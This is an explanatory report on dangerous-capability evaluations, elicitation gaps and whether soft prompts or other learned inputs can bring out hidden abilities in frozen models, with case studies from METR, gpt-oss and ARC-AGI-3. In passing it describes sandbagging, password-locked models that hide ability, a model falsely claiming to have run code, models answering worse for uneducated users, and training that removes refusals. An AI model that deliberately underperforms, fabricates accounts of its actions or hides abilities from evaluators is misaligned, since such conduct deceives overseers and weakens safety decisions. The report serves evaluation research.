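# Can learned inputs reveal capabilities that dangerous-capability evaluations miss?

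## Capability evaluations and the ways to adapt a frozen model

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and outside groups run some of their own. The result depends on both the model and elicitation, the testers' effort to get the model to perform as well as it can. Testers usually give the model better instructions, more attempts or extra software tools, but they can also train it further. A less familiar option, between these two, is to leave the model unchanged and train only its input. Researchers have made trained networks perform new tasks this way, so ordinary tests may miss abilities that a trained input would bring out.

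### How developers use the results

An evaluation consists of tasks, a set-up (instructions, tools, limits on time or attempts) and a scoring rule. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results for a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once in one cybersecurity suite, and averaged a 59% success rate on a separate benchmark. On real software with no planted flaws, it solved fewer than half of the medium and hard challenges and none of the hardest.

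*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that many developers have plans that take effect when a model does well enough on such tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's procedure. Staff run automated tests, each with an indicative score that they set beforehand. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results and can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or ask for a deeper study. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

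Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reported that the company could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. By 1 September, it had enough evidence to classify Astra as Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that decision, delays to parts of the model's development and release, and limits on who could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

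A table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also ties protections to capabilities. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans protections including automatic misuse filters, access controls and security measures. The table also recommends measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to follow those on its own.

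Under either policy, if a score is too low, the model may be released with weaker protections than its actual abilities require.

### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that fails a task under one set-up may still be able to complete it under another. Let *s(c)* be the model's score under set-up *c*, and let *C* contain every set-up that a capable user or attacker could arrange. Testers measure *s(c₀)* for one set-up *c₀*, but the safety question concerns the largest value of *s(c)* in *C*. If *c₀* belongs to *C*, this maximum is at least *s(c₀)*. The difference between the maximum and *s(c₀)* is the elicitation gap, and testers who leave a large gap have under-elicited the model.

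OpenAI accepts the point in its framework, which treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". To narrow the gap, it tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at the highest settings and with the best available scaffolds (software around the model that helps it plan and use tools). If it intends to publish the weights, it would also test what further training brings out. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the whole purpose of these evaluations is to bound abilities from above. This is a good objection, because a decision to release a model with light safeguards rests on a claim that the model cannot do something, and no single failed test establishes that. Testers can at best search *C* widely enough to make a large remaining gap unlikely.

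This is also why a score means little on its own. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, a claim about a model's abilities that omits how the testers elicited them is a claim about a testing configuration. The scoring rule is part of that configuration. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes average performance from the best a system can do once someone has removed incidental obstacles, such as a CAPTCHA. Irregular's 59% is closer to a measure of average performance, while its "20 of 22 at least once" is closer to a measure of the best the system can do.

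The lower bound holds only for the tasks in the test, which may be a poor sample of the ability that matters. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of writing attacks for known software flaws. But OpenAI was concerned that the model's training data might have included test material, a problem called contamination, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Georgetown University's CSET describes as voluntary, asks signatories to use state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares that request with what eight developers had reported about one model each. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described methods such as extra computing time, tools and repeated attempts. The entries for the other five read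 "Not Mentioned". The comparison doesn't list trained inputs among either the Code's examples or the methods the three developers reported.

### From text to next-token probabilities

Before a language model processes text, a program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with its embedding, a row of numbers from a table that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A text of *n* tokens becomes a grid of numbers with *n* rows and *e* columns, where *e* is the length of an embedding. A series of layers then transforms the grid, combining information from different positions in the text. Finally, the model produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model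 again.

The numbers that govern these steps, including the embedding table, are the model's weights, which are set by training. A training program compares the model's prediction with the right answer and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. It then works backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. A frozen model's weights no longer change. The same input always gives the same probabilities, so anyone who wants different behaviour has to supply a different input.

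A model can accept more inputs than text can express. Its embedding table has a limited number of rows, but the layers above it will process any row of *e* numbers, whether or not it matches a token.

### Six ways to adapt a model to one task

Suppose the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative, and we have a few thousand correctly labeled reviews. The methods below are ordered by how much they change the model, from least to most.

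A hard prompt is ordinary text. *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts* (Lester and Constant, 2022) gives the example of putting the question "Is the following movie review positive or negative?" before the review "This movie was amazing!" The prompt may also include a few labelled reviews as examples. The model stays unchanged, and the user needs only a way to send it text. Users find good prompts by trial and error, either by hand or with an automated search through possible wordings.

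A soft prompt replaces the question with vectors, extra rows of numbers that need not correspond to any token. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to adapting models efficiently, explains that this turns a search among separate wordings into a continuous problem, which gradients can solve. The trainer starts with, say, 20 vectors, places them before the embedded review and runs the model. If the model gives "negative" a high probability for a glowing review, the loss is large. The program computes gradients back through all the layers, as in ordinary training, but updates only the 20 vectors. After many reviews the vectors change little, and the same 20 then go before every new review.

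*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced the method. The embedded text is a matrix *Xₑ* with *n* rows, the soft prompt is a matrix *Pₑ* with *p* rows, and the model receives the two stacked as [*Pₑ*; *Xₑ*]. Training changes only *Pₑ*, to raise the probability of the right answer. For the paper's largest model, a version of Google's T5 with 11 billion weights, a prompt of five vectors contained 20,480 trained numbers, or 4,096 per vector.

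A learned input mapping goes further and changes the input itself. This is the central step in reprogramming, which gives a frozen model a new task by changing its inputs and reinterpreting its outputs. For example, a frozen network that sorts news articles into sport and business could be reprogrammed to sort reviews into positive and negative. A small trained function alters each review before it enters the network, and a fixed rule then reads "sport" as positive and "business" as negative. The trainer adjusts the function, again with gradients through the frozen network, until the answers are correct. The output rule can also be trained. Lester and colleagues describe a related method in which Hambardzumyan and colleagues trained only the input and output parts of a language model and got reasonable results on classification.

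Prefix tuning, which Li and Liang introduced in 2021, adds trained vectors at the input and at every deeper layer. In the film-review example, each layer receives its own trained vectors, whereas a soft prompt affects later layers only through the computations of earlier ones. The weights stay fixed, but prefix tuning is not strictly an input-only method because it also adds vectors inside the model.

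LoRA changes what a model's weights do by training a small set of added numbers. *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024) describes it as using rank decomposition matrices. For example, a weight matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. Together these hold 65,536 numbers, and only those are trained on the film reviews. Full fine-tuning uses the reviews to adjust every weight in the model.

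Lester and colleagues compared soft prompts with full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight tests of English comprehension. Fine-tuning did better on the smaller models, but soft prompts matched it at 11 billion weights. The tasks were short, with short answers, and very different from breaking into a computer network. The researchers had also trained their T5 models further on ordinary text before freezing them. Without that preparation, T5 tended to begin every answer with a special marker left over from its original training. On many tasks, soft prompts never got the medium-sized models to produce a valid label, so those models scored zero, although the researchers expected that fine-tuning would easily correct the problem. The failure of a soft prompt is therefore only weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, as is the failure of a hard prompt.

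### What access each method needs

| Method | What changes | Access needed to train it | Access needed to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt | The wording of the input | Text only | Text only |
| Soft prompt | A few vectors ahead of the embedded text | Embeddings and gradients | A way to feed in vectors |
| Learned input mapping | A function that converts each input, sometimes with another for outputs | Gradients back to the input | A way to feed in converted inputs and read the outputs |
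| Prefix tuning | Vectors at the input and at every deeper layer | Gradients at every layer | A way to insert vectors at every layer |
| LoRA | Small matrices added to the weights | Weights and gradients, or a fine-tuning service | The adapted model |
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | Weights and gradients, or a fine-tuning service | The adapted model |

Training a soft prompt normally requires computing gradients through the whole model, even though the model does not change. It can also be done without gradients, by trying many small changes to the vectors and keeping those that help, but this is usually slower. Using a trained soft prompt requires only an ordinary run of the model with a few extra vectors at the start of the input. Most public services accept only text, so their users cannot submit a soft prompt even if somebody else has trained it.

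Outside evaluators can sometimes fine-tune a model but not train a soft prompt for it, even though a soft prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into black-box (queries and answers), grey-box (a limited view of the internals) and white-box (full access). It classes fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box and gradients as white-box. An evaluator with grey-box access could therefore upload the labelled film reviews to a developer's fine-tuning service, which would change the weights of a copy of the model, but could not get the gradients needed to train a single soft-prompt vector. This obstacle depends partly on how access is arranged, since a developer can offer white-box tools through an interface that keeps the weights on its own servers.

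Adding trained inputs to the set-ups in *C* can raise but never lower the highest score that testers might find. It also makes that score harder to interpret. Lester and Constant note that a soft prompt can condense information from thousands or even millions of examples, so the prompt may have supplied some of the ability the model then shows. Can learned inputs reveal dangerous abilities in a frozen model that standard evaluations miss? When a learned input succeeds, how can an evaluator tell whether the model already had the ability or the input supplied it?

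## What counts as a latent capability

A latent capability is an ability that a model has but does not show under the inputs people have tried so far. Such an ability is hard to establish because evaluators see only outputs. Cognitive scientists face the same problem with people. Since the 1960s, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, they have distinguished competence (the underlying capacity) from performance (what someone does on a particular occasion). *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies this distinction to language models and points out that performance can understate or overstate competence. A student who knows the material may panic and do badly on an exam, while one who doesn't may do well by cheating. Soft prompts raise both possibilities, since a model that scores low without one may still have the ability, but a high score with one may be closer to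 cheating.

### Exhibiting and possessing a capability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally defines what it means for a model to exhibit or possess a capability, and for that capability to be hidden. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across inputs that represent the task. It possesses the capability if some "reasonable" prompt gets the model to exhibit it, meaning a prompt that does not itself effectively provide the capability. A capability the model possesses is hidden from a developer or auditor who does not know such a prompt. It can therefore be hidden from an auditor but known to an attacker who has found one.

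Their example is translating single French words into English. A prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable because it contains no French vocabulary. It would not be reasonable to include a French–English dictionary in the prompt, since a model that knew no French could then succeed by looking up each word.

A failed test is still inconclusive under this definition, since a better prompt may exist. The definition also excludes abilities that only fine-tuning would bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues wanted to cover the abilities that a misaligned model or someone misusing a model through a developer's interface could exploit, though someone who has the weights can do more.

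*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a capability is present only if average performance over a range of prompts stays above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. A skill that one odd prompt unlocks would not count. The looser definition is better for safety because an attacker needs only one prompt that works, though the stricter one may suit a customer choosing a product. The paper also calls a capability latent if prompting or steering brings it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Soft prompts don't fit this division because they are prompts that someone has to train.

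What counts as a latent capability also depends on what counts as "the model". In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) identify a language model with the function that turns a list of tokens into scores for the next token. They treat the tokenizer, the sampling procedure and any instructions the developer inserts as background conditions. On a strict reading, a soft prompt is not an input to that function, because it is not a list of tokens. An ability that only a soft prompt can elicit belongs to the layers above the embedding table, but people who send the model text may never encounter it.

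### How much a soft prompt can hold

An evaluator can read a text prompt and see whether it contains the dictionary. Nobody can read a soft prompt this way because it is a block of numbers, so it helps to first consider how much it could contain.

In a model with an embedding width of 4,096, 16 soft tokens contain 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 adjustable numbers, which take up 1,048,576 bits, or about 131 kilobytes, at 16 bits each. Sixteen ordinary tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256 carry at most 16 × log₂ 128,256 ≈ 272 bits, or 34 bytes, so the soft prompt has almost 4,000 times as much room. It could hold about 13,000 dictionary entries such as "chien, dog" at ten bytes each, or more than half a million answers to four-option questions at two bits each.

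In practice, models can use only a fraction of this space. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained vectors that made a frozen model reproduce a chosen text. With one vector, Llama-3.1-8B, which has an embedding width of 4,096, reproduced 1,568 tokens from a book almost perfectly. It reproduced 792 tokens when the text was a string of random words, which knowledge of English could hardly help it predict. The researchers estimated that the vector contributed about 4,900 bits of information about the book text, roughly 7% of its nominal capacity. In smaller models, capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. If the same held here, 16 vectors would supply about 78,000 bits, or just under 10 kilobytes, which is enough for nearly a thousand dictionary entries.

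Reciting a text is easier than using it, however. To use a stored answer key, a model must also match each question to the right entry. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) used a form of prefix tuning to store a document. When they trained the prefix to predict each next token in the document, the frozen model memorised the text but did poorly on other kinds of question about it. It answered a wide range of questions only when they trained the prefix on artificial conversations about the document.

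### When the prompt supplies the skill

A soft prompt may have enough capacity to store a dictionary but only select a skill that the model already has. Selecting one skill out of a million takes just 20 bits. The important quantity is how much information about the task the prompt had to contain before performance rose.

Translation ability can be tested fairly directly. If the model correctly translates unrelated words that were not in the prompt's training data, it must have had most of that vocabulary already. If it translates only the words in the training data, the prompt is probably supplying the translations. Skills that follow a rule are harder to judge, because training could put the rule into the prompt, and the model would then succeed on new cases too.

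Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure for this. The trainer presents examples one at a time and, before each update, records how many bits of surprise the correct answer causes (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it). Excess description length, or EDL, is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*,

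where ℓᵢ is the surprise at example *i*, *n* is the number of examples and *L* is the trained model's average surprise on new examples. Suppose that a model guesses on four-option questions, at a cost of two bits each. If one example is enough to make it answer everything correctly and confidently, the EDL is two bits. If its surprise falls steadily from two bits to zero over 1,000 examples, the EDL is about 1,000 bits. The final scores are the same, but in the second case the training data had to supply far more.

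*Bits That Count* applies EDL to fine-tuning and finds that eliciting an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to elicit the ability. The calculation is the same whether the trained numbers are weights or soft tokens, so an evaluator could also use it for a soft prompt. A low EDL is a sign of an existing skill only if the model also improves a lot on new questions. Donoway and colleagues show that training on random labels gives an expected EDL of zero, even if the model memorises them all, because nothing it learns carries over to new questions.

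The number of trained parameters is a much cruder guide to whether a capability was latent. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A 16-token soft prompt has more trainable parameters than that, so its size doesn't show whether it revealed an existing capability or taught a new one.

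This suggests that "reasonable" is a matter of degree. A soft prompt supplies a skill to the extent that success depends on task information in the prompt that was not already in the model.

### Five explanations for the same result

Suppose that a model fails an ordinary test and then passes it with a learned input. There are at least five possible explanations.

Earlier training may have suppressed the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues did this deliberately by training a capable coding model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password.

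A model may also have a skill but not use it. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding by Perez and colleagues that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. The models were able to give better answers, since they did so for other users.

The task may also require a new combination of existing skills. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. With a plain request, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 training steps and others never did. When the researchers exaggerated the colour values in the input, all five succeeded from about 6,000 steps. Before that point the exaggerated request also failed, which is good evidence that the request itself did not supply the skill.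 The difference between drawing out a skill and supplying it is less clear for harder tasks. A prompt that sets out every stage of a cyberattack in order supplies the plan, even if the model could already carry out each stage.

Sometimes a skill goes unnoticed because nobody has tried the inputs that would reveal it. Chowdhury and colleagues ran a large automated search for prompts that cause unexpected behaviour, and found some that made the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code that it had not run. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports no sign of this with its own test prompts. Fabrication is a behaviour, not a skill, but a skill could be missed in the same way. This explanation is about what investigators have tried, so it can hold alongside any of the others that place the skill in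 the model.

Finally, the adaptation may have supplied the skill. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a prefix on a 484,000-token textbook of Kalamang, a language with very little written material, and tested it on a frozen Llama model with eight billion weights. With the prefix, the model translated from Kalamang into English and scored 11 points higher on chrF, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, than it did with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in its prompt. The model could already read a grammar and write English, but its knowledge of Kalamang came largely from the prefix. This makes the case very close to the dictionary prompt, except that people can't read the information in the prefix.

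### Refusal and inability

A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may or may not know how. On Harding and Sharadin's account of capability, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They use quotation marks because they do not assume that models are agents. A model that refuses has not tried, so its refusal is almost no evidence about whether it would have succeeded.

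Developers can largely remove this problem by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, one trained to comply with every request, much as OpenAI does. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists aversion to harm among the reasons even a helpful-only model might underperform. It argues that further training should remove the aversion if developers include some dangerous tasks, because the model would probably show the same reluctance on those tasks. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to remove because a model could confine it to a few important tests.

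A soft prompt that turns a refusal into a correct answer shows a weakness in the model's safeguards, but it reveals a missed capability only if the helpful-only version of the model also failed to answer correctly.

A model can also seem to lack a capability because it fails to produce the required format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can keep track of another person's false belief. A model without chat training may be unable to reply in the required form but still show this ability in the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. T5's zero scores on SuperGLUE had a similar cause. Donoway and colleagues expect models to learn a format quickly and a capability more slowly, and recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

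### The argument for using learned inputs

The case for adding learned inputs to dangerous-capability evaluations has four premises:

1. Standard evaluations miss performance that some input would bring out.
2. Learned inputs reach behaviour that hand-written prompts do not.
3. What they reach was already in the model.
4. Finding it improves the risk estimate beyond what fine-tuning already gives.

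As stated, the first premise is easy to confirm and almost impossible to refute, since one example proves it and no search can cover every input. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have brought out latent capabilities in numerous cases, sometimes long after a model's release. The useful version of the premise is that evaluations miss enough performance to change a decision about safeguards. If repeated, stronger searches on models that had already passed their evaluations barely changed the scores, that would be evidence against this version. Gains from new tools would not support it, because the premise is about inputs.

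The claim that learned inputs reach further than text would be wrong if, whenever a soft prompt worked, a text search with similar effort found wording that worked as well. That search has to be thorough, because an evaluator's first few prompts are a weak baseline. Ordinary text revealed the fabricated code runs in Qwen, for example, but millions of users could have missed them before that. Park and colleagues' exaggerated inputs give the claim some support, but only in a toy image model.

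An experimenter could refute the third premise by showing that the same method works equally well on a network that never had the chance to learn the skill, such as one with random weights. A high EDL would also count against the premise. An experimenter can also test the premise by withholding the answers during training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) does this by rewarding a model at random, and proves that such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. If performance still improves, the rewards cannot have taught the answers, though the model may have learned to make better use of information in the questions.

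A 131-kilobyte file that made a public model useful to a bomb-maker would be a serious problem even if the file had installed the skill rather than brought out a latent one. But whoever trained the file to install it would have needed suitable data. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, while the barrier to teaching a new one is higher and more predictable.

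The fourth premise is the most demanding, because fine-tuning is a strong alternative to soft prompts. Redwood Research counts training a soft prompt as a form of capability-specific fine-tuning. How much a soft prompt adds depends on which attacker the evaluation is about. An attacker who can send only text cannot use a soft prompt, so a soft prompt's success may overstate what that attacker could do. An attacker who has the weights can use one, but can also fine-tune. The premise would fail if fine-tuning on the same data revealed every skill that soft prompts revealed, required no more resources, and showed just as clearly where the skill came from.

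Soft prompts and fine-tuning could give different results. A 16-token soft prompt contains 65,536 trainable numbers, as many as LoRA trained for a single weight matrix in the earlier example, and a large model has hundreds of such matrices. A soft prompt therefore has less room to install a skill, so its successes are easier to interpret as evidence that the model already had the skill. Fine-tuning can also damage other abilities. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 54.7% to 45.3% as they enlarged a LoRA adapter, but only to 54.3% as they enlarged a prefix. Those experiments were designed to install knowledge, so the results may not apply to searches for existing capabilities.

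Evaluators can also restrict fine-tuning so that it installs less. Kane and colleagues updated only 5% of the parameters in a LoRA adapter for Qwen. This recovered 64% of the code fabrication that training the whole adapter produced, but neither of two control behaviours that the earlier prompt search had also failed to find. They did not compare their method with other auditing tools in a realistic setting. Still, if restricted fine-tuning can separate latent abilities from installed ones, there is much less reason to give soft prompts a special role.

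## How far evaluations have fallen short of reachable performance

The first premise in the argument for learned inputs is that standard evaluations miss performance that some input would bring out. Researchers have been measuring gaps between measured and reachable performance for several years, and some are very large. But besides changing the input, most of the studies gave the model tools, more attempts or further training, so a large gap does not necessarily mean that a soft prompt alone would have improved performance.

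### Gains measured in training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares gains on different tests by converting them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Raw scores are hard to compare because ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a reading test may be improvements of very different sizes. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing *C* reaches a certain score with the help of some technique, and a model without the technique would need to be trained with a larger amount *C′* to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′/C*.

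GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, came in several sizes. On SuperGLUE, the version with 6.7 billion weights did better with a few solved examples in its prompt than the version with 175 billion weights did without any. OpenAI trained both on 300 billion tokens, so training compute was roughly proportional to size, and the larger version used about 26 times as much (175 / 6.7). The examples therefore improved performance more than a 26-fold increase in training compute did. On two other tests, they helped only as much as doubling the compute.

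Davidson and colleagues also studied chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. On two sets of maths problems, this helped a Google model with 62 billion weights more than scaling it up to 540 billion would have, a gain of about 9. They found smaller gains when they repeated the calculation with more recent models.

Those are the only two techniques in their main comparison that change nothing except the prompt. Others involve fine-tuning or extra software. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to use a web browser, and the resulting model, WebGPT, had a gain of about 13 on a question-answering test. In another technique, a model writes 100 solutions to a maths problem and a second model picks the best, which gave a gain of more than 26. Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

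These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and often could calculate only a lower bound from other people's results. The unit can also make a modest improvement look enormous, because if extra training compute barely raises a test score, even a small improvement is equivalent to a huge amount of compute.

### METR's GPT-4 agents

METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured the gap in performance between versions of GPT-4 by testing them as agents on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering difficult questions. In a simple agent program, the raw model succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and use tools, succeeded on 30%. METR then improved the prompts, added tools and had another model choose the best of eight possible actions at every step.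 The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase from 30% was not statistically significant.

METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make an agent dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it competently for such work, though it expected that substantial improvements were still possible. *Frontier Lag* describes the results as evidence that elicitation matters much more than the difference between model versions, but METR's figures don't support that. OpenAI's further training improved performance about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent, and METR's own improvements added much less than either.

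The jump from 5% to 30% may also overstate the real gain. METR spent only a day or two on the prompt for the raw model, and thinks a better one would probably have narrowed the gap. It also kept some groups of tasks only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had succeeded on at least one of them, which may have exaggerated the differences between the agents. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and full access to the weights might have produced larger gains.

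With the same model, two more elaborate open-source agent programs performed noticeably worse than METR's simple one. Adding tools and new instructions can therefore make the score a worse estimate of what the model can do, so evaluators need to compare several set-ups and keep the best.

### OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

Unlike these two studies, the later *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) focused on dangerous capabilities. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outcomes, to stop the model from refusing. They also trained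 it on biology tasks with a web browser and on cybersecurity challenges with a browser and a terminal.

Scores on many of the biology tests rose substantially. On one set of written questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The trained version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and the removal of refusals, so testing a helpful-only model with a browser from the start would have avoided much of this gap.

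The cybersecurity results barely changed. On professional-level challenges, the improvement was within the margin of error, and in simulated computer networks every version scored 0% without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time. The researchers also tried training the model on a stronger model's successful attempts and having it choose among several possible next steps. Neither added more than four percentage points.

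More attempts would have helped, but the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and decided that even the trained model did not reach the High level in either area. Much stronger elicitation did not change the decision in this case.

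The study could still have underestimated what an attacker could do. The training sets were small, the agent software was simple, and OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the model's original training data without testing the effect of restoring it. The result also may not apply to newer models. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the cybersecurity failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI placed at its Critical level a year later, is far more capable as an agent, so the same effort might have a much larger effect on it.

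### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The largest recent gaps come from ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test of simple puzzle games with no instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people.

In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the test software. After each move, the software discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material, the score on the public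 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The average human tester scored an estimated 48%.

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, has since used both kinds of set-up. Its standard set-up lets a model carry forward notes it selects, while its adapted set-up preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with the adapted one. At medium reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much reasoning the model does before it acts, the scores were 38.6% and 98.4%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted set-up even with reasoning effort set to none.

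*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored 100% with the adapted set-up and 70.3% with the standard one. The test could not have shown a larger gap for this model, because no score can exceed 100%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a larger gap, scoring 97.5% with the adapted set-up and 49.8% with the standard one. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% in its general results table without naming the set-up.

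These improvements came from the surrounding software giving the model different material, much of which the model had produced earlier in the game. Nobody changed the weights or trained an input to get them.

The Decoder reported that ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's July results by saying that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. This is a good reason to use one for ranking models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that if each team tests its own model with its own best scaffold, differences between the scaffolds can be mistaken for differences between the models. TNW found that people had made this mistake when they compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard set-up, on which Astra scored 62.7%. But a set-up that treats every model equally can still understate what all of them can do, which is a bigger problem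 for a safety evaluator.

OpenAI also had reasons to investigate Sol's score, which looked implausibly low beside the model's other achievements, and a higher score would be good publicity. A developer whose model does badly on a test of weapons knowledge has less reason to look for faults in the test, because a low score lets it release the model with lighter safeguards.

### Which gains a learned input could have produced

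A learned input can replace instructions, solved examples or a description of the required answer format, but it cannot add a browser or recover text that the software has deleted.

A soft prompt also cannot give the model another attempt, although it may make each attempt more likely to succeed. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. With *p* = 5%, twenty attempts give a 64% chance. To match this with a single attempt, a soft prompt would have to raise *p* from 5% to 64%.

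None of these studies trained a soft prompt, so the last column of the table is an estimate based on what each study changed.

| Model and test | What changed | Result | Could a learned input alone have done this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 on SuperGLUE | Solved examples in the prompt | Compute-equivalent gain above 26 | Probably, since soft prompts matched fine-tuning on this test with T5 |
| Google's 62-billion-weight model on maths problems | Examples of written-out reasoning in the prompt | Compute-equivalent gain of about 9 | Probably, if it made the model write out its reasoning |
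| Raw GPT-4 on METR's tasks | OpenAI's further training | 5% to 30% | Perhaps partly, since METR had put little work into the raw model's prompt |
| June 2023 GPT-4 on METR's tasks | Prompts, tools and a choice among eight actions | 30% to 38%, not significant | Only the part that came from better prompts |
| gpt-oss-120b on written biology questions | Training and a web browser | 0% to above the 20% expert baseline | It might have stopped the refusals, but could not have supplied the browser |
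| gpt-oss-120b on professional cybersecurity challenges | Training and a web browser | Within the margin of error | There was no clear gain to reproduce |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on public ARC-AGI-3 games | Reasoning kept, old history summarised | 13.3% to 38.3% | At most partly, by getting the model to write better notes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Adapted set-up | 70.3% to 100% | At most partly, for the same reason |

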